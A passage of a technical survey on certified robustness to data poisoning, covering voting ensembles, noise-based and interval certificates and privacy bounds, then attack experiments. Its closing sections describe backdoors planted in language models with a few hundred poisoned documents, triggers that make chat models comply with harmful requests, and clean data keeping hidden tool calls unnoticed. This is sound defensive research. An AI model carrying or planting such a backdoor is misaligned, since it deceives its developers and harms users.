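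Jia and colleagues also proved that their radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone. For any larger budget, some learning algorithm would produce the same vote shares on clean data but change its prediction, or tie, after poisoning. That algorithm may look nothing like a neural network, so the model that the defender trained may withstand far more poisoning than the certificate guarantees.

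### Noise over the whole training set

*RAB* (2020) keeps every training sample and adds Gaussian noise to each. The defender trains a model on the noisy copy, repeats this with fresh noise and takes a vote among the models, so that the noise masks small changes to the data. The experiments covered neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbor classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small collection of photographs.

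The proof treats the training set as one long list of pixel values, from 0 for black to 1 for white. It limits the Euclidean distance between the clean list and the poisoned one, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction holds up to a total distance of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 1$ and a vote of 99% to 1%, the limit is 2.33.

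That limit applies to the attacker's combined changes to the whole dataset. If $m$ poisoned images each move by a distance of 1, the total distance is $\sqrt{m}$, and the certificate covers at most five such images. If the same total were spread evenly over 13,007 images, each could move by only 0.02. Covering 260 images that each move by 1 would require a $\sigma$ of about 7, seven times the range from black to white, and noise that strong would leave almost nothing in the images to learn from.

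### Combining subsets with noise

BagFlip, a 2022 defense for discrete data, draws a random subset of the training data and then randomly changes some of the pixel values and labels in it. Its certificates hold if the attacker alters a limited number of samples and a limited number of pixels in each, however much each pixel changes.

Rose and Oprea extended this to many kinds of noise and attacker in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. Their attacker has four limits:

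- the number of training samples altered,
- the distance that each altered sample may move,
- whether its label may change,
- the distance that the test image may move, which is where a trigger would go.

The attacker may replace samples but not insert or delete any. For each base model, the defender draws a random subset, adds noise to its images and sometimes to its labels, and trains on the result. The defender also adds noise to the test image before the base models vote. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 base models for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble.

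Drawing a random subset before adding noise leaves far fewer changes for the noise to mask. If an attacker alters 2% of the 13,007 MNIST images of 1s and 7s, or 260 images, a random subset of 100 contains about two altered images on average. The noise then has to mask the changes to those two images rather than to all 260, as RAB's noise must.

The proof considers each possible number $s$ of poisoned samples in a subset. For each one it calculates how far the attacker can shift the probability distribution of the noisy data, using a family of measures called f-divergences, and then averages over $s$. The simplest measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the attacker cannot touch the test image, this measure limits the share of the vote that the attacker can move to

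$$\sum_{s=0}^{k} P(s)\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right],$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of drawing $s$ poisoned samples and $\varepsilon$ is the distance each may move.

With 260 poisoned images and subsets of 100, about 87% of the subsets contain poison. Plain bagging assumes the attacker controls all of those votes, so it certifies nothing. If each poisoned image can move by at most 1 and $\sigma$ is also 1, the formula limits the attacker to changing 46% of the votes, so a prediction with a lead of more than 92 points cannot be overturned. Rose and Oprea use other f-divergences that give tighter limits. Their method reproduces the certificates of bagging, RAB and BagFlip as special cases.

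BagFlip's proof is exact for a learner that uses information about which samples each subset contains. The real base models don't use this information, so the real ensemble may be more robust than its certificate indicates.

Rose and Oprea compared their defense with RAB on the 1s and 7s. The backdoor attacker could move each poisoned training image and the test image by at most 1, but could not change labels. RAB had no useful certified accuracy beyond 0.5% poisoning, or 65 images, while their defense certified more than 45% of test images at 2% poisoning.

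A distance of 1 is small. The attacker could turn one black pixel white, or shift all 784 pixels by about 9 of the 255 brightness steps. The limit for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, which is enough to shift every color value in the image by about 2 steps.

When the attacker could also change labels, some certificates on the 1s and 7s reached 3.5% of the training set, or 455 images, again with a limit of 1 on each image. This took strong noise on both images and labels. Randomizing labels helped only on tasks with two classes. With ten classes, plain bagging did at least as well, probably because a model can recover an object from noisy pixels but has only the label to learn from.

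The advantage over plain bagging disappears quickly as the permitted change per image grows. On the full MNIST set, with subsets of 100 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the certificates were much larger than bagging's when each image could change by a distance of 1. At a distance of 2, they were only slightly larger than bagging's, which already allow unlimited changes to each image. An attacker can reach a distance of 2 by painting a two-by-two-pixel white square on a black background.

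More noise would extend the certificates, but it would also make the base models less accurate and the votes closer. Even without poison, plain bagging was always more accurate than the noisy ensembles. Rose and Oprea therefore recommend plain bagging when the attacker can make large changes.

The yellow square backdoor on the stop signs changes labels and adds a high-contrast patch, so it violates two of the limits behind the 45% result. Noise gives useful extra protection against faint edits to correctly labeled images, but little against an attacker who can submit whole new images.

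The type of noise matters less. Gaussian noise gave the best certificates in most settings. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit applied to the sum of the pixel changes and poisoning was below about 1.2%. Laplace noise had a slight advantage under the same limit when poisoning was 1.5% or more.

The defender can also put the randomness into the training algorithm. Differentially private training limits the size of each sample's gradient, the direction in which that sample pushes the model's parameters, and adds noise to every update. This bounds how much a few samples can change the distribution of trained models. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines that bound with noise on the test image, and its certificates cover inserted and deleted samples.

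The same paper adds noise at test time to Deep Partition Aggregation. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 5 of 50 partitions, and the noise ensures that a trigger can shift at most 20% of the votes of clean base models. The attacker then controls at most 10% of the vote through poisoning and 20% of the remaining 90% through the trigger, for a total of at most 28%. The defender trains the 50 models only once, because the training data need no noise.

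### Bounding every parameter

All of these methods protect an ensemble or a noisy training procedure. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead analyzes the ordinary training of a single model. The method fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, then tracks an interval for each parameter, containing every value the attacker could make that parameter take.

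Before training, each interval is a single point. Training then processes the data in small batches. For each batch, the method calculates the range of gradients that every sample could produce, given all the parameter values that are possible so far. It then works out the lowest and highest average gradient that an attacker could cause by altering up to $n$ samples in the batch. If these are $\Delta^L$ and $\Delta^U$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the interval for a parameter $\theta$ becomes

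$$[\theta^L,\ \theta^U] \;\leftarrow\; [\theta^L - \alpha\Delta^U,\ \theta^U - \alpha\Delta^L].$$

At the end of training, the intervals contain every model the attacker could have produced. If all parameter values in the intervals give the same prediction on an input, poisoning cannot change that prediction. For a backdoor, the calculation also lets the input vary within a chosen set of triggers. The guarantee does not rely on voting or estimated probabilities.

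The attacker may alter a limited number of samples slightly, or replace them entirely. If the attacker can replace samples, training has to cap each sample's gradient, because a single extreme sample could otherwise move the parameters by any amount.

The intervals can grow quickly. Suppose a batch holds 100 samples, the learning rate is 0.1, and each sample's gradient for one parameter must lie between −1 and 1. Replacing one sample changes the average gradient by at most 0.02 and the parameter by at most 0.002. If an attacker can replace one sample in each of 1,000 batches, the parameter could end up 2 higher or 2 lower than in clean training, a large change for a typical network weight. With batches of 10,000 samples, the change would be a hundred times smaller. Real intervals grow faster than in this example, because uncertain parameters make the gradients of clean samples uncertain too.

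The intervals are also wider than they need to be. The method assumes the attacker can poison $n$ samples in every batch, although a real attacker can poison only $n$ in the whole dataset. It also computes the worst case for each parameter separately, although there may be no single poisoned dataset that causes them all.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues applied the method to household energy consumption data, medical images and autonomous driving. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extended it to training sets with added or removed samples. They also tightened the bounds with mixed-integer programming, which solves optimization problems where some variables must be whole numbers.

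They also suggest combining the approach with voting ensembles. If intervals could prove that a base model withstands several poisoned samples, the ensemble's certificate would grow without any change to the defense.

### Exact answers on small models

When an interval method fails to certify a prediction, either the model is vulnerable or the intervals are too wide. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can tell these cases apart on very small problems. The method encodes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one mixed-integer program, and a solver searches for the most damaging attack.

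Each attack the solver finds gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage, and each proof gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the result is exact. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate. This approach measures the damage, such as the number of test errors, that a fixed budget can cause, whereas a certified radius measures the budget needed to change one prediction.

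The models had a single linear layer, and the training sets were tiny: 80 flowers from the Iris dataset, 320 patients from a diabetes dataset, and 100 artificial points in two interlocking half-moons. The solver had one hour for each problem. On the half-moons, it could prove which label-flipping attack was worst only for budgets of five flips or fewer. Even those few flips moved the decision boundary far enough that the model misclassified many points.

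Existing interval methods certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting that Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues tested, even where the exact calculation produced informative limits. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the test problems were small, and interval methods were designed for larger datasets, where one poisoned sample makes up a smaller share of each update. A certified accuracy of 0% is therefore weak evidence that a model is vulnerable.

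The number of possible attacks grows rapidly with the budget, which limits the exact approach. There are about 3.9 million ways to flip four labels out of 100, 75 million ways to flip five, and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. For up to about four flips, a computer can retrain the model for every combination. Beyond that, the solver has to rule out large groups of attacks at once, using bounds that get weaker as the budget grows. The program also gets larger with every training step, and a neural network adds a yes-or-no variable for each neuron, each sample and each step. CIFAR-10 networks train on 50,000 images for many passes through the data, so they are far too large for this approach.

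For larger datasets, one can instead bound the minimum from above and below, as Gupta and colleagues did for label flips against linear classifiers. Their bounds on Census Income were among the closer pairs. The table gives averages for five of their other datasets.

| Dataset | Training samples | Lower bound (flips) | Upper bound (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emo, text encoded by a language model | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 |
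| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Tweets, encoded by their words | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 |
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |

In the best case, the upper bound is about four times the lower one. On 11 of the 15 datasets, the lower bound averaged less than one flip, so for most test points the proof ruled out almost nothing. The average can also be misleading because the lower bound can vary widely between test points. On Census Income, it was zero for about 85% of test points but above 500 for 5%.

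We can't tell from a large gap alone which bound is loose. For the digits, the minimum does seem to be tiny in some cases, because Gupta and colleagues found one image of a 0 for which flipping just two training labels is enough to make a linear classifier classify it as a 4. For the pullovers and shirts, the true minimum could be anywhere from a handful of flips to more than a thousand.

The lower bounds are weak for the same reason that exact certification fails on large problems. The solver can handle only a small part of the data at a time, so each lower bound is a sum over small parts. A linear classifier can often fit every label in a small part and still give the attacker's answer, in which case that part adds zero to the sum. Larger parts would be harder to fit and give better bounds, but solving time can grow exponentially with their size.

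## What one guarantee covers: a prediction, a test set or a whole model

A certified accuracy curve is computed as if the attacker could use the full budget to poison the training set differently for each test input. A real attacker has to choose a single poisoned training set, and ten changes that overturn one prediction may leave the next one intact. The curve therefore understates how accurate the ensemble would be under any one attack.

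### One attack, many predictions

Suppose three base models, each trained on its own partition, judge whether a photograph shows a stop sign. They vote on three test photographs.

| Photograph | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | wrong | 0 |
| B | wrong | right | right | 0 |
| C | right | wrong | right | 0 |

The ensemble is right about all three photographs, each time by two votes to one. One changed vote would reverse any of these results, so certified accuracy at a budget of 1 is 0%. But one poisoned sample can affect only one model. If the attacker puts it in the first partition, the ensemble gets A and C wrong but B right, because model 1 was already wrong about B. Poisoning either of the other partitions also leaves one photograph correctly classified, so the worst possible accuracy at this budget is 33%. With two poisoned samples,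 the attacker controls two of the three votes on every photograph and can make the ensemble get all three wrong.

In the appendix to their Finite Aggregation paper, Wang and colleagues do the same calculation for real ensembles. For every set of partitions the attacker could reach, they count the test inputs that are safe, then take the lowest count. With 50 partitions, there are 50 cases to check for one poisoned sample and more than ten billion for ten, and Wang and colleagues report results only for a budget of 1. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the guaranteed accuracy rose from 67.85% to 68.79%. The largest gain in any of their settings was 0.96 percentage points, and there was none on MNIST.

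In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) made collective guarantees practical to compute for larger budgets. A collective guarantee bounds how many predictions in a set can be changed by one shared poisoning budget. They wrote the attack as an integer program with one yes-or-no variable per partition, and a solver searches for the choice of partitions that changes the most predictions.

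The full program was too slow for tasks with ten classes, so Chen and colleagues split the 10,000 test images into small groups. They let the attacker use the full budget again on each group, then added up the losses. This still overstates the damage, but by less than the ordinary curve, which is equivalent to using groups of one image. The table compares the two ways of counting.

| Dataset and partitions | Budget | Certified accuracy, full budget for each input | Certified accuracy, budget shared within groups |
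|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 5 | 58.64% | 61.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 10 | 47.05% | 51.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 10 | 45.71% | 48.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 25 | 23.15% | 26.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50 | 10 | 82.46% | 83.85% |

The gains are small. With 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, sharing the budget means it takes about two more poisoned samples for certified accuracy to fall to 50%.

On two smaller datasets with two classes, Chen and colleagues could solve the program exactly. With 20 partitions of a bank's customer records, one poisoned sample can change at most 401 of 10,000 predictions by the ordinary count and 282 by the exact count. At a budget of five poisoned samples, the limits are 5,314 and 5,070. The relative gain shrinks because the number of possible attacks grows so fast with the budget that one of them is likely to hit nearly all the vulnerable predictions at once.

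An ensemble whose training subsets overlap at random has weak guarantees even when the budget is counted properly. When Chen and colleagues drew 50 random subsets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, both kinds of guarantee fell to zero at a budget of 5. Some images appear in six or more subsets by chance, so an attacker who changes five well-chosen images can affect more than half of the base models. The bagging certificates of Jia and colleagues avoid this problem because they apply to the ideal vote over all possible subsets. The guarantees in the table depend on assigning images to subsets with a hash function, which limits how many base models each image can affect.

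Shared budgets also explain only a little of the gap between certificates and attacks on overall accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* attributes the gap partly to treating each test input as a separate target and partly to assuming that one poisoned sample gives the attacker control of a whole base model. The second must matter far more than the first in the MNIST case with 1,200 partitions, where the certificates end at 600 poisoned samples. An attacker who controls more than half of the base models can change every prediction at once, so a collective guarantee would also fall to zero at around 600.

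### The inputs an attacker would choose

The certified accuracy curve overstates the damage an attack can do across the whole test set, but its median can make a targeted attack look harder than it is. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the median certified radius is 9, so about half of the test photographs have less protection or none. In measurements by Wang and colleagues, the ensemble misclassifies about 30% of the photographs without any attack. It classifies another 2.3% correctly but without a certificate against even one changed sample. This share grows to 7% if the attacker can change three samples and to 12% with five.

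An attacker who wants to get one malicious file past a filter can prepare many candidates and use the one with the smallest radius. If the training data and the hash function are public, the attacker can train the same ensemble and compute the radii. A loan applicant has less choice, because the attack must target the applicant's own form. The relevant number for the lender is the radius of that one prediction, which could be 0 or 24 in an ensemble with a median radius of 9.

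A collective guarantee doesn't protect a single target either. If the guarantee is that 51% of predictions won't change, the attacker may still be able to choose which ones are in the other 49%.

Certificates based on random subsets also have a chance of being wrong, and Wang and colleagues point out that this chance accumulates in a service that keeps answering new inputs. In the bagging experiments, the defender accepted a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in a batch of 10,000 test images was wrong. Over a thousand such batches, the chance of at least one wrong certificate could be as high as 63% if errors in different batches are independent. Partition voting doesn't have this problem because its proof involves no estimated probabilities.

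### Bounds on overall error

A whole-model guarantee bounds the model's overall error or its trained parameters, as the interval methods in the previous section do, but need not guarantee individual predictions. Steinhardt and colleagues studied a defender who removes outliers, for example samples too far from the center of their class, and then trains a classifier on the remaining data. The attacker can add poisoned samples equal to a fraction $q$ of the clean data, but only those that pass the outlier rule have any effect.

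Let $F$ be the set of all samples that would pass, and pick any model $\theta$. The average loss of the model the defender ends up with, counting clean and poisoned samples together, is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i) \;+\; q \max_{z \in F} \ell(\theta; z),$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the clean samples, $\ell$ is the loss on one sample, and the total is divided by $n$. Training selects the model with the lowest total loss, so the defender's model can't do worse on the poisoned dataset than $\theta$ does. And no poisoned sample can cost $\theta$ more than the worst sample in $F$. For example, if $\theta$ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and no permitted sample has a loss above 0.2, then adding 30% poisoned data can't raise the defender's loss above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09.

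To find a good $\theta$, Steinhardt and colleagues start with a model, find the permitted sample on which its loss is highest, adjust the model to reduce that loss, and repeat. The best model they find gives the upper bound, and the samples they collect form an attack. This is why the loss the attack causes is often close to the bound.

The bound on test loss assumes that the dataset is large enough for loss on the training data to be close to loss on new data, and that outliers in the clean data do not strongly affect the model. Under a simple outlier rule, worst-case loss stayed below 0.1 on two image tasks (telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish), even with 30% poisoned data. A classifier that separates positive from negative film reviews was much more vulnerable. Adding 3% poisoned data raised its error from 12% to 23%.

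These results also require an outlier rule that the attacker can't influence. A real defender has to estimate the center of each class from data that may contain poison. An attacker can shift these estimates so that samples the rule should have discarded will pass. Steinhardt and colleagues found that this made the defense considerably weaker on the 1s and 7s.

The size of the permitted set matters even without an outlier rule. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, 3% poisoned data raised the error on 1s and 7s by 2.2 percentage points. When poisoned pixels could be up to three times as bright as a real image allows, the increase doubled to 4.4 points. The increase also depends heavily on the data. The best attacks at 3% raised the error by about 9 points on the dogs and fish and by more than 30 on a collection of emails.

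A targeted attack can succeed even when the average loss is low. The loss function here gives every misclassified input a loss of at least 1, so an average below 0.1 means the error rate is below 10%. The standard MNIST test set has 2,163 images of 1s and 7s, so the model could still misclassify up to 216 of them, including a single image chosen by an attacker.

The bound doesn't cover backdoors, because it applies to test inputs that come from the same source as the clean training data, and inputs with a trigger don't. The sign detector with the yellow square backdoor lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photographs. A guarantee on overall error could have held for that detector even though it classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

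### Guarantees from private training

Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether any one person's data was in the training set. The training algorithm adds random noise, so the same data can produce many different models. If the algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private, changing one training sample can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and less influence for a poisoned sample.

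Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a guarantee against poisoning. They give the attacker a cost that measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal, averaged over the noise in training. One change can shrink a nonnegative cost by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ changes can shrink it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. To reduce the cost by a factor of $\tau$, the attacker therefore has to change at least

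$$k \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln \tau$$

samples, where inserting, deleting or replacing a sample each counts as one change. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, halving the cost takes at least 7 changes and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. With $\varepsilon = 1$, these numbers fall to 1 and 3.

If the cost measures errors over a whole test set, the guarantee, like a bound on overall loss, can hold even when the model fails on a particular input. The theorem also applies to a single input. Suppose that training on clean data produces a model that misclassifies a certain stop sign in 1% of runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten changes to the training data can raise this to at most 2.7%. But the developer deploys the model from one run, and that model may still misclassify the sign.

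To certify the prediction itself, the defender can train many private models and let them vote, much as in bagging. If 99% of the votes are for the right answer and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 39 changes to the training set can raise the other 1% to at most 49%, so the prediction is safe up to that budget (ignoring the error from estimating the vote). The certified budget falls to 3 changes with $\varepsilon = 1$ and to 0 with $\varepsilon = 4$. Strong privacy would give useful certificates, but it often makes the models less accurate, as Chen and colleagues note.

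Ma and colleagues also attacked private models. In one test, the attacker wanted a regression model with $\varepsilon = 1$ to give a high rating to a poor red wine. Altering 100 of the 1,598 wines in the training set, or 6.3%, substantially reduced the attacker's loss. The theorem allows this, since it guarantees only that 100 changes will leave the loss above $e^{-100}$ of its original value, which is practically zero. In all their experiments, the attacks did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attacks were weak.

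Private training of neural networks usually relies on a weaker definition, which allows a small probability $\delta$ on top of the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$. Under this definition, the guarantee disappears at a finite budget. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and a cost that starts at its maximum, Ma and colleagues' formula can't rule out a cost of zero after 13 changes.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues refined the calculation and applied it to single predictions by analyzing more carefully how the effects of several changes add up, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* improves on their certificates. It replaces the single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ with a curve that gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$.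 It also checks each combination of insertions and deletions separately, such as three insertions and two deletions, instead of treating all sets of five changes alike. The resulting certificates are tight for the standard private training algorithm, as those for bagging are.

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) studies models that many participants train together without pooling their data. Privacy can apply to individual samples or to everything one participant contributes. In the second case, the budget is the number of malicious participants, however many samples each one poisons. The main experiments used easy two-class tasks, such as telling 0s from 1s or airplanes from birds.

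### Inputs that contain a trigger

Let $x$ now be a photograph of a bare stop sign and $x_t$ the same photograph with a sticker on the sign. A certificate for $x_t$ covers the first of these statements, but the developer would like the second:

$$A(D')(x_t) = A(D)(x_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(D')(x_t) = A(D)(x).$$

The first means that poisoning hasn't changed the model's answer on the stickered sign. The second means that the model gives the stickered sign the same answer that a cleanly trained model would give the bare sign. They differ whenever the sticker alone would change a cleanly trained model's answer. For example, if a sticker covers most of the word "STOP", an ensemble trained on clean data might classify the sign as a speed-limit sign by 35 votes to 10. The certified radius is then 12, even though the certified answer is wrong.

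Published certified accuracy curves are usually computed on ordinary test images, so they don't account for the votes that can be lost to a sticker alone. A developer can paste various stickers onto test images and recompute the curve, but the results apply only to those stickers.

A guarantee of the second kind has to limit the trigger. Without a limit, the attacker could cover the entire stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign, and a good model ought to change its answer. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* therefore defines backdoor robustness with two limits, $R$ on the distance between the clean and poisoned training sets and $\rho$ on the distance between the original and triggered inputs. The prediction must stay the same for every combination of training set and input within these limits. Larger values of either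 limit use up more of the same lead in the vote, so allowing a larger trigger generally means tolerating fewer poisoned samples.

### Training sets that already contain poison

Researchers normally compute certified radii from clean training data, as Chen and colleagues note. A developer who downloads a dataset may have only the poisoned version, and a radius computed from it covers changes to that version.

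The voting theorem still holds, because it applies to any pair of training sets. If an ensemble trained on the downloaded set has a radius of 17 on some input, an ensemble trained on any set within 17 insertions and deletions of the downloaded one makes the same prediction on that input. The clean set is one of these only if the attacker made at most 17 changes.

Suppose an ensemble has 50 partitions and, after clean training, would correctly classify a particular stop sign that has a sticker on it. The votes would be 44 for "stop", 5 for "speed limit" and 1 for another class, so the radius would be 19. The table shows what the developer might see after two attacks of different sizes.

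| Images the attacker inserted | Votes for "stop" | Votes for "speed limit" | Other votes | Prediction | Radius the developer computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 5 | 1 | stop | 19 |
| 12 | 32 | 17 | 1 | stop | 7 |
| 250 | 7 | 42 | 1 | speed limit | 17 |

In the last row, the attacker has put five images into every partition and made most of the base models predict the wrong label. The ensemble's prediction is therefore wrong, yet its radius is 17, nearly as large as that of the right answer under clean training. The certificate is still correct, because deleting any 17 images would leave the wrong label with a majority. Recovering the clean dataset would take 250 deletions, far more than the radius covers.

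The row with 12 images shows a less obvious problem. The attack fails, as the clean radius of 19 guarantees, but the developer sees a radius of only 7. Even if the developer knew that the attacker had inserted exactly 12 images, a radius of 7 couldn't confirm that clean training would have given the same answer.

Each poisoned sample can reduce the radius by at most one, so a clean radius of $r$ is at least $r - b$ after $b$ changes. To confirm the prediction from the poisoned data, the developer needs a computed radius of at least $b$, which is certain only when $b$ is at most $r/2$. In this example, the ensemble withstands any 19 changes, but a developer with only the poisoned data can be sure of confirming the prediction for at most 9. The developer also needs a limit on $b$ from an outside source, such as a record of who could write to the dataset, because they can't distinguish the first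 row from the last using the votes alone.

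## Attack experiments on models without a guarantee

Attack experiments give upper bounds on the number of poisoned samples needed to change a model's behavior. Most use ordinary training with no certified defense, so their bounds apply to models trained that way.

### Image and image-text models

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* reports that early backdoor attacks on image classifiers needed to poison about 1% of the training set on average when the poisoned images carried plausible labels. On CIFAR-10, that is 500 images. A similar rate for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, would mean altering about a million images.

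Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, needed a smaller share for a different goal, making a network misclassify one chosen photograph without any trigger. They made faint changes to correctly labeled images, because someone checking the data could spot the easier attack of inserting the chosen photograph with the wrong label. A network learns by following gradients, so they adjusted the images until their combined gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as that of the mislabeled photograph. Changing 0.1% of ImageNet, about 1,300 of its 1.28 million photographs, by at most 8 brightness steps per pixel was enough to fool a standard network trained from scratch. They usually kept the budget below 1%, which on CIFAR-10 means fewer than 500 images.

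Models that learn from images paired with captions were much easier to attack. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoning 300 images in a collection of 3 million pairs (0.01%) created a backdoor with an attack success rate of about 50%. Making the model misclassify one chosen image took fewer poisoned pairs. Three out of 3 million worked in 40% of training runs, and 15 out of 15 million worked in 20%. The attack did worse on the larger collection even though the poisoned share was the same and there were five times as many poisoned pairs. Each success rate came from only 32 models, so chance could explain much of the difference.

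These figures depend heavily on the test setup. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared published attacks under common conditions and found that small changes in the setup could greatly affect how well the attacks worked. They also found that existing attacks may not work in realistic settings. A budget of "1% of CIFAR-10" therefore means little without knowing the network, the training schedule and the limits on the attacker.

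### 250 documents at every size

Developers train larger language models on more text, so each new generation would be harder to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text. In what were then the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning, Souly and colleagues used the gibberish backdoor described earlier to test whether an attacker needs a fixed share.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The largest model was therefore trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and amount of text. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through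 the text and trained with three random seeds, making 72 models in total.

To measure the attack, they had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 meant visibly garbled text. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200, while 100 were too few for the attack to work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack.

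The main comparison increases model size and dataset size together. Larger models learn more from each example, which should help the attacker, while larger datasets might dilute the poison, which should help the defender. If attacks need a constant number of poisoned examples, it could be because neither effect matters or because the two roughly cancel. The runs with half and double the usual text change dataset size alone and show little dilution, but they cover only a fourfold range of data on the two smaller models.

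A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Here the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed training from halfway through the original run and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. For a given number of poisoned samples, the attack succeeded about equally often at every share.

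They also started from three different checkpoints, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the original 143,000 batches, and trained only on poisoned samples. The backdoor was strong after four batches of 1,024 samples each, about 4,100 in total, regardless of how much clean text the model had already learned from. Fewer poisoned samples were enough when spread over more batches. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, so packing the poison into a few batches wastes most of it. An outsider who cannot control the order of the training data would get the more efficient arrangement by default.

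### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when they ended with the trigger and refuse them otherwise. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned samples.

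They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, using the switch to German as the backdoor. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

An automated search for a simple formula that fits the Llama results produced

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

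where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned samples and $n$ the size of the dataset. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples when $n$ is 1,000 and 34 when it is 100,000. At ten million it would take 36. The required count grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is almost no growth at all. The formula for the Pythia experiments does not contain the dataset size. Souly and colleagues warn that a slightly different range of data, or a different choice of permitted operations, could lead the search to another formula, so the figure for ten million is only a rough guide.

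The learning rate, a routine developer setting that controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, affected the required poisoning budget more than the amount of clean data did. On GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 samples, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest setting.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) also found a threshold of this kind. Its poisoned examples paired harmful requests containing a trigger with the one-word answer "Sure", so the training data held no harmful answers. After about 50 such examples, the fine-tuned models nearly always said "Sure" when the trigger was present, across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The Llama models often went on to give the harmful answer, in up to about 80% of cases, but GPT-3.5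 Turbo mostly stopped after "Sure". The number of poisoned examples that is enough to install a response may therefore not be enough to cause harm.

*SilentCall* shows that such a threshold can be imprecise. With fewer than 750 poisoned examples, no backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered requests, but weaker backdoors may have appeared. Near the threshold, four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples but different random seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so the loss did not indicate which runs had acquired the backdoor.

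In those runs, clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden but did not affect whether the attack succeeded. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models made the hidden call on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. A backdoor that activates without its trigger is easy to notice, so the clean data helped the attacker.

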